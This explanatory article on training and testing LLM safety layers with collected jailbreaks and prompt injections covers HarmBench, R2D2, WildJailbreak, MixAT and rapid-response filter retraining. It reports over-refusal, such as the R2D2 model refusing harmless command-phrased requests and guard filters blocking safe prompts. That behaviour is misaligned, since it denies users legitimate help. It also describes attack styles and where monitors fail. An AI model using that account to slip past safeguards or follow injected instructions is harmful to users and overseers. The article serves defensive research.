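# Training and testing each layer of a language model's safety system with collected attacks

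## The layers of a safety system and how collected attacks are used on them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Users have looked for ways round these refusals for as long as public chatbots have existed. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers collect jailbreaks from forums, research papers and companies' own records, and use them to train defences and to measure how well those defences work.

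Developers rarely rely on the model alone to stop attacks. They also filter its inputs and outputs, and some monitor its internal computation. Together, these defences make up the safety stack, and each one is a layer. A layer trained on known attacks may not stop new ones, because it may have learned only the examples rather than something general about attacks.

### What each layer can read and block

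Suppose a user wants a dangerous chemical recipe and disguises the request as part of a story. The text first reaches the input filter, which is usually a guardrail model, a separate, smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The filter can reject the request before the main model generates any text, but it must base that decision on the prompt alone. If it reads only the latest message, it will also miss a harmful purpose that the user has spread over several messages. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for deployed systems, therefore recommends that filters take the earlier conversation into account.

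If the request passes, the main model processes it together with the operator's instructions and the rest of the conversation. The defence at this layer is the model's own training, and the model blocks a request by refusing it. While the model runs, an activation probe can read its activations, the numbers the network computes at each step. The probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns that accompany harmful requests or answers, and it can halt the reply. *AI Security Leaderboard* rates such monitors as harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, because they depend more on the model's processing and less on surface wording.

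The output filter comes last and reads the answer. A disguise in the prompt matters less if the answer plainly gives harmful instructions, though an oblique or encoded answer can still get through. The filter may also come too late if the model takes actions as well as writing text. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a systematic review of 272 studies, that an output check cannot undo a tool action that has already run.

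A request can end in four ways: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports results by these outcomes for a small experiment with a guardrail called Jev. As an input filter, Jev blocked 517 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a standard list of plainly harmful requests. It also blocked 24 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set that includes safe questions that merely sound dangerous. The main model refused only three more of the harmless prompts, so the filter caused nearly all of the over-refusal (the blocking or refusing of harmless requests).

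The same accounts don't show how much the 517 catches added, since the model might have refused most of those requests anyway. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests, each written in three wordings from indirect to blunt with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. The monitors flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. With each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. The best of the four guardrail models caught 55% of the answered ones. Two activation probes caught 21% and 22%, which qualifies the claim that probes are the harder layer to get past. These results came from softer phrasing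 alone, without an attacker adapting to the model or the monitors.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is the victim: someone else has planted instructions in an email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads while doing the user's task. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks Gemini, Google's model, to summarise unread emails. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward private messages to the attacker. (They call this indirect prompt injection and class jailbreaks as a direct form; the bare term usually means the indirect kind.)

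A layer trained to detect harmful content may miss an injected instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study from the security company Zenity, found that Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of directly harmful requests but only 27.4% of injections hidden in data. A filter that reads only the user's message will also miss an injection hidden in an email, because it never receives the email.

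Jailbreaks and injections also call for different responses, which affects how a developer labels the training data. The model should normally refuse a jailbreak, but when it encounters an injection it should ignore the planted instruction and complete the user's task. A model that refuses to summarise the inbox because it contains an injection also fails the user.

### Preparing a collection

To train on an attack, a developer pairs the prompt with the correct response and adjusts the model or filter until it gives that response. To test with an attack, the developer sends it and records what happens. The same prompt cannot be used for both, because a filter that stored every training prompt and blocked exact matches would score perfectly on those prompts and stop nothing else. Testing on near copies of the training prompts is almost as misleading, so most of the work on a collection goes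 into finding out how many distinct attacks it contains.

Prompts are easy to collect in large numbers. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues merged from published data, holds 445,752 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, from 48 sources, and 1,094,122 harmless prompts, from 14. Two sources supply 58% of the jailbreak prompts and four supply 81%, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of the number of distinct attacks.

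A data set can still be repetitive after exact duplicates are removed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read model internals, describes a released attack file whose prompts share one request and differ mainly in the text appended to it. A detector could do well on that file by learning to recognize that request. The study's replacement file has 850 different requests under the same attack. Copies also appear across data sets, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which examines prompt-injection detectors, cites an evaluation method that removes duplicates both within and across data sets.

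Each attack then needs one label for its mechanism, such as role-play, encoding, translation or automated search, and another for the harm that a successful answer would do. Mechanism labels let a developer keep a whole family of attacks out of training, and with harm labels, they can find that a filter which performs well on average is weak on a subject such as chemistry. JailbreakDB has neither kind of label. Its five columns hold the operator's instructions, the user's prompt, a yes-or-no jailbreak label, the source, and a yes-or-no label for whether the prompt uses an evasion tactic. It counts undisguised harmful requests as jailbreaks. The source column sometimes names an attack method, but a developer who wants to split the collection by mechanism still has to do some labelling first.

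The developer also has to check that the attacks work on an undefended model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected its attacks partly on this basis, requiring a success rate of at least 30% on some model in its group. Without such a check, a defence can appear to stop an attack that would have failed anyway. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the small model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to only 24.8% on average after various attacks had rewritten them. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the model to parse.

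The underlying requests also need checking, because some may not be harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published study and found that they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly violated the policy it was meant to violate.

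The next step is to add harmless look-alikes, because a filter trained only on attacks tends to block anything that resembles one. NotInject, for example, consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. But poorly chosen look-alikes can undo some of the benefit of training on attacks. When Karne trained a guardrail model on harmful requests in all three wordings, its catch rate on the requests that Gemma answers rose from 24% to 98%, and it also improved on unfamiliar benchmarks. Adding harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark wiped out the improvement on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Karne thinks these prompts taught the guard to discount indirect phrasing. Harmless requests written in the same range of wordings as the harmful ones removed the false alarms on indirect phrasing.

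The last step is to split the attacks into training and test data. A random split puts variants of the same attack in both sets, whereas a split by family reserves whole kinds of attack for the test. The sparse-autoencoder study applied 12 attacks to 808 harmful requests, trained on five of the attacks and tested on all 12. One of the seven held-out attacks was chosen because its structure differed most from others of its type.

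### From the worst attack to a list of attacks

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, which comes from research on image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A} L\big(\theta;\,a(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the adjustable weights of the model or filter, $x$ is a request drawn from the distribution $D$, and $y$ is the correct response to it. $A$ is the set of alterations that the attacker may make, and the loss $L$ grows as the actual response departs from $y$. For each request, the inner maximum finds the alteration that increases the loss most at the current weights. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. The search starts again after every adjustment, since the worst attack on the new weights may be different.

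With images this is at least approachable, because $A$ can be something like "change each pixel by no more than a small amount". With language, $A$ contains every rewording, format and language that preserves the request. Shi and colleagues call the task of enumerating all possible attacks intractable. So developers use the attacks they have, $a_1,\dots,a_m$, on the $n$ requests they have:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(\theta;\,a_j(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

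The average has replaced the maximum, and a short list has replaced the full set. For any one request,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(\theta;\,a_j(x),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{j\le m} L\big(\theta;\,a_j(x),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} L\big(\theta;\,a(x),\,y\big)$$

Training lowers the average failure rate on the collected attacks. This average is a lower bound on the failure rate against the best possible attack, so it can fall to zero while the latter stays the same. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 collected attacks on a request, its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who knows the one that works succeeds every time. The collected attacks are also out of date, because people found them against earlier models and filters.

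Any setting of the weights that handles the listed prompts minimises the second formula equally well. That includes settings that capture what attacks have in common, but also the lookup table and anything in between that happens to separate this particular pile of attacks from this particular pile of harmless text. This is the room for overfitting. (In practice "adversarial training" covers a range. Shi and colleagues use it loosely for any method that trains on adversarial data, while Hong and colleagues reserve it for training that keeps adding newly generated attacks, which partly restores the repeated search.)

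Fomin pooled 18 data sets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 samples, and trained simple classifiers on the activations of four language models. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same data sets, and 0.912 when the test data set was left out of training. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

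A plausible cause is that many of the data sets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can infer a prompt's label by recognizing its source. A second classifier could name the source data set 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not call this the cause, since deleting the 14 most suspicious features barely changed the score. Also, 0.912 is well above chance, so the classifiers had learned something that carries over to unseen data sets, though very unevenly. With the usual cut-off, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of one unseen set of attacks on agents and 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark.

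Detectors do not always fail on attack families held out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions, holding each of four attack families out of the training data in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. The task is narrow and all four families have the same goal, which probably makes transfer easier. The harmless prompts for training and testing were also split from a single pool, so this is an easier test than Fomin's.

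### What a second filter adds

The usual argument for several layers is that one catches what another misses. An added layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the others. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first lets 100 through. If the second filter's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all attacks pass both. If it instead misses half of those 100, 5% pass both. Testing each filter separately would show a 10% miss rate in either case, so it would not reveal this fivefold difference.

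If each of the two filters wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, each blocks 500 out of 100,000. Together they block about 998, just under 1%, if their errors are independent, and 750 if half of the errors coincide. The more the filters flag the same requests, the fewer harmless users they block together, but they also catch fewer attacks. Harmless requests normally far outnumber attacks, so even these small error rates can block more harmless users than attackers.

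Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that receive the same input. With miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses, the share that passes both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the invented example the square root equals 0.09, so the 5% case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

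Some overlap in what different safeguards miss seems normal. Karne compared 21 pairs of monitors and found that in 15 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several safeguards separately and found that most of the overlap occurred because some harmful answers are easy to get out of the model whichever safeguard is in place.

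A six-layer stack of safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model from 2023, let through 57% of attacks. Testing each layer separately and counting only the requests that got past all of them gave an estimate of 47%. Adding a guardrail model as a seventh layer cut the measured rate to 2%, but the guardrail model alone let through only 3%. The seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, although the layers tested separately refused only 60 between them. Some layers alter the prompt or the instructions, and the altered text triggers refusals that no layer produces alone. These percentages come from an old model and a difficult set of harmless prompts, but the problem of estimating a stack's performance from its separate layers is more general.

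### Reading a success rate

A static test sends the same prompts to every defence, while in an adaptive test the attacker adjusts to the defence and tries again. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing one version of a filter with the next, but a defence may score well only because the set lacks an attack that would beat it. One filter in the Vicuna experiment blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. At the same threshold, it stopped all 100 prompts that contained a machine-generated string but none of 100 attacks written in fluent sentences. Shi and colleagues report that many defences that did well on their static set failed after small adaptations to the attacks.

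Both kinds of test usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. A grader, often another language model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Hong and colleagues gave one grader the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attack prompt. The measured success rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

Even a grader with a steady overall accuracy can distort a comparison. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

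$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Because its errors lean in different directions, one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

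The number of attempts can matter even more. In one published comparison, an attack method allowed 392 sampled answers per request scored 89%, and another method allowed only one scored 31%. With 392 tries, an attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the small model Llama 2 7B. With 50 tries each and a setting that makes answers more random, 83% of the requests succeeded.

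A safety system can also reach an attack success rate of zero simply by refusing everything. Hong and colleagues tested a simple phrase-matching output filter that came fairly close to this. On six commercial and other hosted models, it cut attack success from 26.5% to 2.7% but lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points.

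## HarmBench and WildJailbreak: training the model on public attack collections

Retraining the model itself changes its weights, so it can affect how the model handles harmless requests as well as attacks. Most public experiments use small open models because outside researchers can't retrain the commercial ones. In 2024, HarmBench trained a model against a single automated attack that kept adapting to it, while WildJailbreak trained one on a large fixed collection built from tricks real users had tried. Both models are long out of date, but later work has run into the same problems.

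### A model trained against one attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 510 harmful requests, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image, on subjects from cybercrime to copyright. Attack programs turn each request into jailbreak prompts. Developers may not tune an attack or a defence on the 410 requests reserved for testing. The grader, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, counts an attempt as successful if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if the code it writes has errors, so that a model doesn't look safe merely because it is incompetent.

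The first comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. No method worked on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one. Larger models within a family were no harder to attack than smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained a model with a method called R2D2, which uses attacks found by an automated search for text to append to the request. One search took about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip, too long to start afresh at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step it takes eight from the pool, improves them a little against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Unlike training on a fixed list, R2D2 repeats some of the search for attacks as the model changes, but only within one family of attack.

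The training makes the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Ordinary conversations in the training data are there to preserve the model's other abilities. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which starts from the same base model but had no training to refuse. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, on HarmBench's 200 self-contained text requests:

| Attack family | Zephyr | R2D2 model |
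|---|---|---|
| Appended machine-generated string (used in training) | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| No attack, plain request | 83.0 | 1.0 |
| Templates written by people | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| Templates evolved by a program | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| Persuasive rewording | 31.1 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting by another language model | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| Repeated rewriting with a branching search | 83.0 | 76.5 |

The success rates of four other methods that search for strings also fell from around 80% to almost nothing. The training therefore carried over to attacks it had not used. It also helped quite a lot against human-written templates, but barely helped when another language model rewrote the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can give broad robustness, since every attack became weaker, but that it may need several dissimilar attacks to generalise.

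One possible explanation is that appended strings and templates leave the original request intact, whereas rewriting replaces its wording. A model that had learned to spot HarmBench-style requests would do well against the first group and badly against the second. This would also fit the 48% success rate of requests that refer to an attached passage, even with no attack applied. But it doesn't explain why a simple method in which a language model writes the prompts from scratch succeeded only 1.6% of the time.

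Two later papers each retested the released R2D2 model on 40 HarmBench requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate for repeated rewriting of 60% in its results table and 40% in its text. *MixAT* (2025) reports only 7.5% for repeated rewriting, but 65% for persuasive rewording, which had looked fairly weak in the original test. Differences in set-up can evidently change which attack looks most dangerous. Still, the original test and both retests each found a family of attacks that worked on a large share of requests.

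### Refusing a style instead of a request

While chatting with the R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The requests in HarmBench tend to be commands, and the model seemed to have learned to refuse commands. To check, they wrote 40 harmless requests phrased as commands. Zephyr answered all of them, while the R2D2 model answered 42.5%. *MixAT* retested the R2D2 model and found that it answered 30% of them, and a third of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest.

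HarmBench's own check had missed this. It used a test of general conversation, on which the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable model scored 6.5. Multiple-choice tests can miss it too, because testers usually run them without the formatting that marks a message as a user's turn in a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues added that formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while Zephyr refused none.

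If the model refuses requests because of their style, harmful requests in another style should get through. Some did, but fewer than the story example suggests. Politely reworded harmful requests succeeded 12.5% of the time on the R2D2 model and 52.5% on Zephyr, though the true rates may be higher because the grader wrongly marked several harmful answers as safe. Learning the style of the training requests therefore explains much of the over-refusal, but probably only part of the weakness against rewriting.

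### Combining tactics and adding harmless look-alikes

WildJailbreak is meant to avoid both problems by using more varied data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and others, describes how the team built it. They began with two public logs of conversations between users and chatbots. From the conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, they kept the nearly 17,000 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. These prompts came from ordinary users who had not been asked to attack the chatbots.

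The team read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, separating each underlying request from the tactics around it and describing any new tactics. This produced 105,438 tactic entries, which the team merged into 5,688 clusters by comparing the descriptions. The exact number depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as one. Separately, the two logs gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, so only about 740 seem to overlap. A third log would probably have added many more, so even this collection can't be assumed to be complete.

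To make training prompts, the team had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two filters removed rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. The team recombined tactics in the hope that new jailbreaks will often be new mixtures of old ones. The data set can't cover all of these mixtures. Even if the tactics and the number per prompt were drawn evenly, its 82,728 disguised harmful prompts would contain less than 5% of the roughly 16 million possible pairs of tactic clusters. The model would therefore have to learn something about the tactics, or about the underlying requests, that also applies to mixtures it has never seen.

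The finished collection has about 262,000 prompts, each with a response, in four groups:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals.
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about making raw sushi safe from bacteria.
- 82,728 harmful requests disguised with the mined tactics.
- 78,706 harmless requests in the same kinds of disguise. One asks, through an elaborate fiction, why left-handed people might face bias at work.

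The last group is the unusual one. If every disguised prompt in the training data is harmful, a model can get all of them right by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, without working out what the user wants. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each style, the style gives no clue to the right response:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{disguised}) = P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{plain}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

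A rule based on disguise alone would then do no better than guessing, so the model has to use the request itself.

To test this, the team trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with different parts of WildJailbreak added. The full version added 50,000 prompts of each kind. In the results, in per cent, the first three columns are attack success rates and the last is over-refusal:

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Separate human-written templates | Disguised harmless requests refused |
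|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |

A model trained only on disguised harmful prompts refused 54.8% of disguised harmless ones. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data cut this to 2.8%.

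In the column of human-written templates, which come from a separate collection, adding the harmless look-alikes cut the success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%. This is more surprising, because a model that refuses more might be expected to be safer here. The model trained without look-alikes had probably learned what WildJailbreak's disguises look like, while the model trained with them had to learn what was being requested, which helps more against an unfamiliar disguise. The look-alikes also added training data, which may account for some of the gain. The harmless prompts that undid Karne's gains on unfamiliar benchmarks did not match the style of the harmful ones as WildJailbreak's do, and this difference may explain the opposite results.

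The model needed training on both plain and disguised requests. Training on plain requests alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests but did little against disguised ones. When trained on disguised requests alone, the model still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the plain harmful requests. Training on the full mixture hardly reduced general ability, as one measure of conversational quality rose slightly and another fell slightly.

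The test prompts behind the 1.7% come from the same generator as the training prompts, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to new attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* calls these prompts "in-domain" and doesn't report a test with some of the tactics left out of training. The 14% on the separate templates is a better guide, though it may still make the model look safer than it is, since users could have pasted similar templates into the chat logs.

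### Perturbing embeddings instead of collecting text

A language model first turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Continuous adversarial training alters these numbers directly and needs no attack text. The method can follow the model's gradients to a small change that does the most damage, so the search for a worst case becomes manageable again, as it is with images. The altered numbers usually don't correspond to any real text, so it isn't obvious that a model trained this way would resist attacks that users can type.

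Xhonneux and colleagues combine two losses. For a harmful request $x$, let $y$ be a refusal, $\hat y$ a harmful answer, and $\delta$ the small change to the embeddings that makes $\hat y$ most likely. Leaving out the weights on the terms, training minimises

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{adversarial loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{utility loss}}$$

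where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer and $D_u$ is a set of ordinary conversations. The first term of the adversarial loss rewards refusing under attack, and the second penalises the harmful answer. The second term has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing the loss by making the harmful answer ever less likely. In early trials this took over, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore limited how far either term could drive the training. They also used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

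Computing one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. *MixAT* estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $20 this way and $192 with R2D2, a proportionally smaller but still large saving.

Some of the robustness transferred to text. On Zephyr, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 5% for machine-generated strings, from 60% to zero for evolved templates, and from 87.5% to 10% for rewriting by another model. The protection seems to come from the perturbations, because fine-tuning without them gave almost none in a control experiment on two smaller models. But transfer to rewriting was unreliable. The success rate of rewriting fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral 7B and stayed at 40% on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

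*MixAT* shows the gaps more clearly by counting a request as broken if any of its attacks works. Its authors also trained a model on persuasive rewordings alone, the mirror image of R2D2. Their results for Zephyr, in per cent, were:

| Training | Persuasive rewording | Machine-generated string | At least one attack works | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
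| R2D2 (strings) | 65.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Continuous only | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

The models trained on strings and on rewordings each do well against the kind of attack they were trained on and badly against the other, and an attacker who can try everything succeeds equally often on both. MixAT combines two kinds of training by perturbing the embeddings of reworded requests, and lowers that attacker's success rate to 15% in the table (the text gives 12.5%). Machine-generated strings were not in its training data, so their 12.5% success rate is a held-out result. That result is probably due mostly to the perturbations, since training with them alone works about as well. MixAT can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the share of XSTest requests the model answered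 from 98% to 40%.

*MixAT* also tested generating all the attacks against the original model instead of updating them during training. This doubled the worst-case rate on Zephyr from 12.5% to 25% and raised it on Llama 3 from 25% to 52.5%. A collection of past jailbreaks is out of date in the same way, because its attacks aren't updated as the model changes.

### Attacks that arrive after the training

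A low worst-case rate applies only to the attacks tested. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) took defences that had looked strong against older attacks and tested them with a newer one. It takes its prompts from a diffusion language model, a type of text generator that need not write from left to right. On Llama 3 8B, the older attacks succeeded 4% of the time or less against the strongest version of MixAT, which had machine-generated strings added to its training, but the new attack succeeded 77% of the time. It succeeded 88% of the time against continuous adversarial training and 98% against the original model.

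Hu and colleagues blame the training requests rather than the search for attacks on them. They argue that a short list of harmful requests covers so little of natural language that even a translation or a change of tense can take the model outside its training data. They use the diffusion model to write many versions of each request, then apply continuous adversarial training to those. This cut the new attack's success rate to 32%. The result is a weaker test of generalisation, because the same method had supplied the training prompts, so the attack was not new to this model.

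The number and quality of the prompts both mattered. In a separate comparison, using 16 generated prompts per request instead of one lowered the new attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Sixteen prompts that worked poorly on the undefended model gave less protection than one that worked well, so checking that collected attacks work matters for training as well as for testing.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the average loss on the generator's prompts, $R_{\text{diff}}$, and the average loss on the true distribution of requests, $R_{\text{pop}}$:

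$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the generator's prompts differ from those that would naturally lead to harmful answers. A better generator therefore gives a tighter guarantee. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly, and both quantities are averages over requests, so the bound doesn't cover the rare request that an attacker searches for.

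Other recent work tries to avoid using collected attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* argues that defences which adjust a model's activations fail on unseen attacks because they depend on a fixed training set, and it proposes simulating the activations of a jailbroken model instead. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training data also included human-written jailbreaks and machine-generated strings. The over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases.

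This seems to conflict with WildJailbreak, where training on plain requests did little to protect against disguised ones. One possible reason is that adjusting a few components leaves less room to memorise the wording of the examples than retraining the whole model does. The starting model may also matter, since one that already recognises harm in disguised requests needs only a little training to act on it. The average could also hide a weakness to one family of attack. R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of the models HarmBench compared, yet one family still succeeded against it most of the time. If a test had ten equally weighted families, a 96.4% average rejection rate could hide one that succeeded 36% of the time.

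## Rapid response: retraining a filter after seeing one example of an attack

Attackers have broken some new defences within hours of their release, and a decade of work on protecting image recognition from attacks has made limited progress. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) cite both in *Rapid Response* as reasons to stop looking for a filter that never fails. They propose that developers watch for successful attacks and retrain the filter soon after each one. This makes training easier, because the filter only has to generalise from an attack the developer has seen to similar ones.

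### From one attack to a retrained filter

Rapid response starts when a developer notices a jailbreak that worked. A language model then writes many similar prompts, keeping the style of the attack but changing the harmful request, because a filter trained on a single prompt could memorise it. The developer adds ordinary harmless prompts, fine-tunes the input filter on the mixture and resets its threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt. Without a new threshold, the retrained filter might catch more attacks only because it blocks more prompts of every kind. Peng and colleagues chose a threshold at which the system refused the same share of prompts in the harmless training data as before retraining.

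RapidResponseBench, built to test the loop, has six attack strategies, including encoded requests, very long prompts, conversations that escalate over several turns, and requests rewritten by another language model. It applies each strategy to three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. One set supplies the attacks to learn from, another tests the same strategies, and the last tests variants of them, such as a different code or a longer prompt.

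Meta's Llama Guard 2 filtered the inputs to GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each strategy, a language model tried 1,000 times to write a similar prompt. Half of the 10,000 to 12,000 training prompts were harmless ones from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT.

The paper compared five methods, including fine-tuning the filter. In another, a language model wrote text patterns, and the system blocked any prompt that matched one. A third trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The other two didn't change any weights. One showed the filter the five most similar known attacks before it judged a prompt, and the other added a protective reminder to the end of the user's message.

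### What one example was enough to teach

After seeing one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned filter cut attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over the three models. About one in 240 of the attacks that had worked before still worked. For the variants, the rate was about one in 16, roughly 15 times as high.

Text patterns also did well on the same strategies, with a more than fifteenfold reduction after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. A pattern matches particular wording, which is the easiest thing for an attacker to change. The simple classifier had the same problem. The fine-tuned filter seems to have learned something about each strategy that still applies when the code or framing changes.

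Most of that came from the generated examples. As a control, Peng and colleagues trained the filter on only the observed attacks, repeated to match the size of the full data set. Attack success across both test sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. Since the amount of training data was the same, the gain must have come from its variety. Text patterns and the simple classifier improved only about twofold.

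The choice of generator mattered less. Among models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, replacing the weakest with the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though not every step up in capability helped. Many of the generated prompts were poor copies, and some had lost the harmful request, so the training data included a few harmless requests labelled as attacks.

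All five methods made the system refuse more harmless WildChat prompts, and fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. But these prompts are a fairly easy test of over-refusal. The filter had trained on other WildChat prompts, which Peng and colleagues think explains part of the result. WildChat's creators had also removed inappropriate content, so it probably contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous. RapidResponseBench also lacks disguised harmless requests like those in WildJailbreak, so a filter that had learned to block every encoded message could still score very well.

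### Attacks nobody has seen yet

Peng and colleagues made all the variants from strategies the filter had already seen. The 93.6% therefore applies to attackers who modify a known attack, and it is little evidence of how the filter would handle a new one. The test was also static, so nobody attacked the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know about the loop may design attacks around it.

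This gap matters less for rapid response than for a defence trained once, because rapid response is designed on the assumption that new strategies will get through for a while. Its value depends on how long each strategy keeps working and how much harm it can do in that time.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of retraining filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic initially trains these filters from written rules instead of observed attacks. For the test, the company took about 16,000 prompts from outside testers' attempts to defeat an earlier version and split them by date. Training on examples generated from the earlier half reduced the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

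A split by date is closer to what a developer faces than a test on variants made by researchers, because people wrote the later attacks and none of them could leak into the training data. But many of the later prompts probably continued earlier attempts, and Anthropic doesn't report how the filter did on strategies that first appeared in the second half. The later testers also didn't face the retrained filter.

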